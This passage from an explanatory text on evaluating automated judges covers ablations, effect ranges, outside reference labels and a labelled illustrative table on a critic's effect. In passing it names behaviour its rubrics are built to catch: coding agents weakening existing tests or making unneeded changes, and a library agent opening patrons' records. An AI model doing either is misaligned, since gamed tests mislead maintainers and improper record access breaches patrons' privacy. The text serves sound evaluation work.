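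An ablation that finds no clear effect may have been too small or too easy. In *AURA* (2026), removing an assistant's components one by one changed its scores on routine actions by at most 0.028, which is within the judge's own noise of about 0.03. But on questions that required looking up facts, the full system scored 0.64 and the bare model scored 0.07. An earlier version of the *JudgeSense* (2026) study used three judges and found that rewording the prompt made no real difference to verdicts on factual accuracy. That conclusion no longer held with 24 judges.

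The library should therefore report the range of effects consistent with its data, such as "Removing the critic changed the score by between −6 and +4 points." This range shows that the effect could still be important, whereas "no significant difference" can sound as if there were no effect.

### Did the score become more accurate?

These comparisons can show that a part changes the score, but not that it makes the score more accurate. When Gerek and colleagues gave their judge more time to reason, the average scores of 107 out of 400 pieces of code changed by more than 0.10. They point out that this doesn't show which setting is more accurate.

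To find out, the library needs an outside reference, such as verdicts by the staff. Suppose they label 200 conversations for one criterion and find that the agent met it in 140. These invented figures compare the judge's verdicts with and without a critic:

| | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Met criteria that the judge passed | 133 of 140 | 126 of 140 |
| Unmet criteria that the judge passed | 12 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
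| Observed pass rate | 72.5% | 66.0% |
| Wrong verdicts | 19 | 20 |

The critic lowers the score by 6.5 points and halves the false-pass rate, but the number of wrong verdicts hardly changes. The critic therefore makes the judge stricter but no more accurate overall. The library might still keep it for the privacy criterion, where a missed breach is worse than a false alarm.

*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) includes an ablation that uses human ratings as the reference. When the researchers replaced a detailed essay rubric with a generic one, the model's agreement with human raters on one set of essays fell from 0.638 to 0.561, where 1 is perfect agreement. This drop is much better evidence for the detailed rubric than a change in the essays' average score would have been.

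The choice of reference labels can also change which version wins. Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand, using a less strict standard for omissions than the one behind the original labels. Against the new labels, judges that split answers into claims did slightly better than the holistic judges, which had been ahead on the original labels. The library's staff therefore have to agree on how complete a good reply must be before they compare two pipelines.

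A reference that covers only part of the purpose can make a useful criterion look worthless. Gerek and colleagues checked their rubrics against software tests, one group of criteria at a time. Criteria about collateral damage, such as weakening the existing tests or making unnecessary changes to other code, barely separated code that passed from code that failed (0.583, where 0.5 is chance). The other three groups scored between 0.760 and 0.773. Code can avoid collateral damage without fixing the reported problem, so meeting these criteria is weak evidence that it will pass, but a maintainer would still want them in the rubric. If the library used patrons' satisfaction ratings as its reference, the privacy criterion could look just as useless, because patrons rarely find out that the agent has opened their records.
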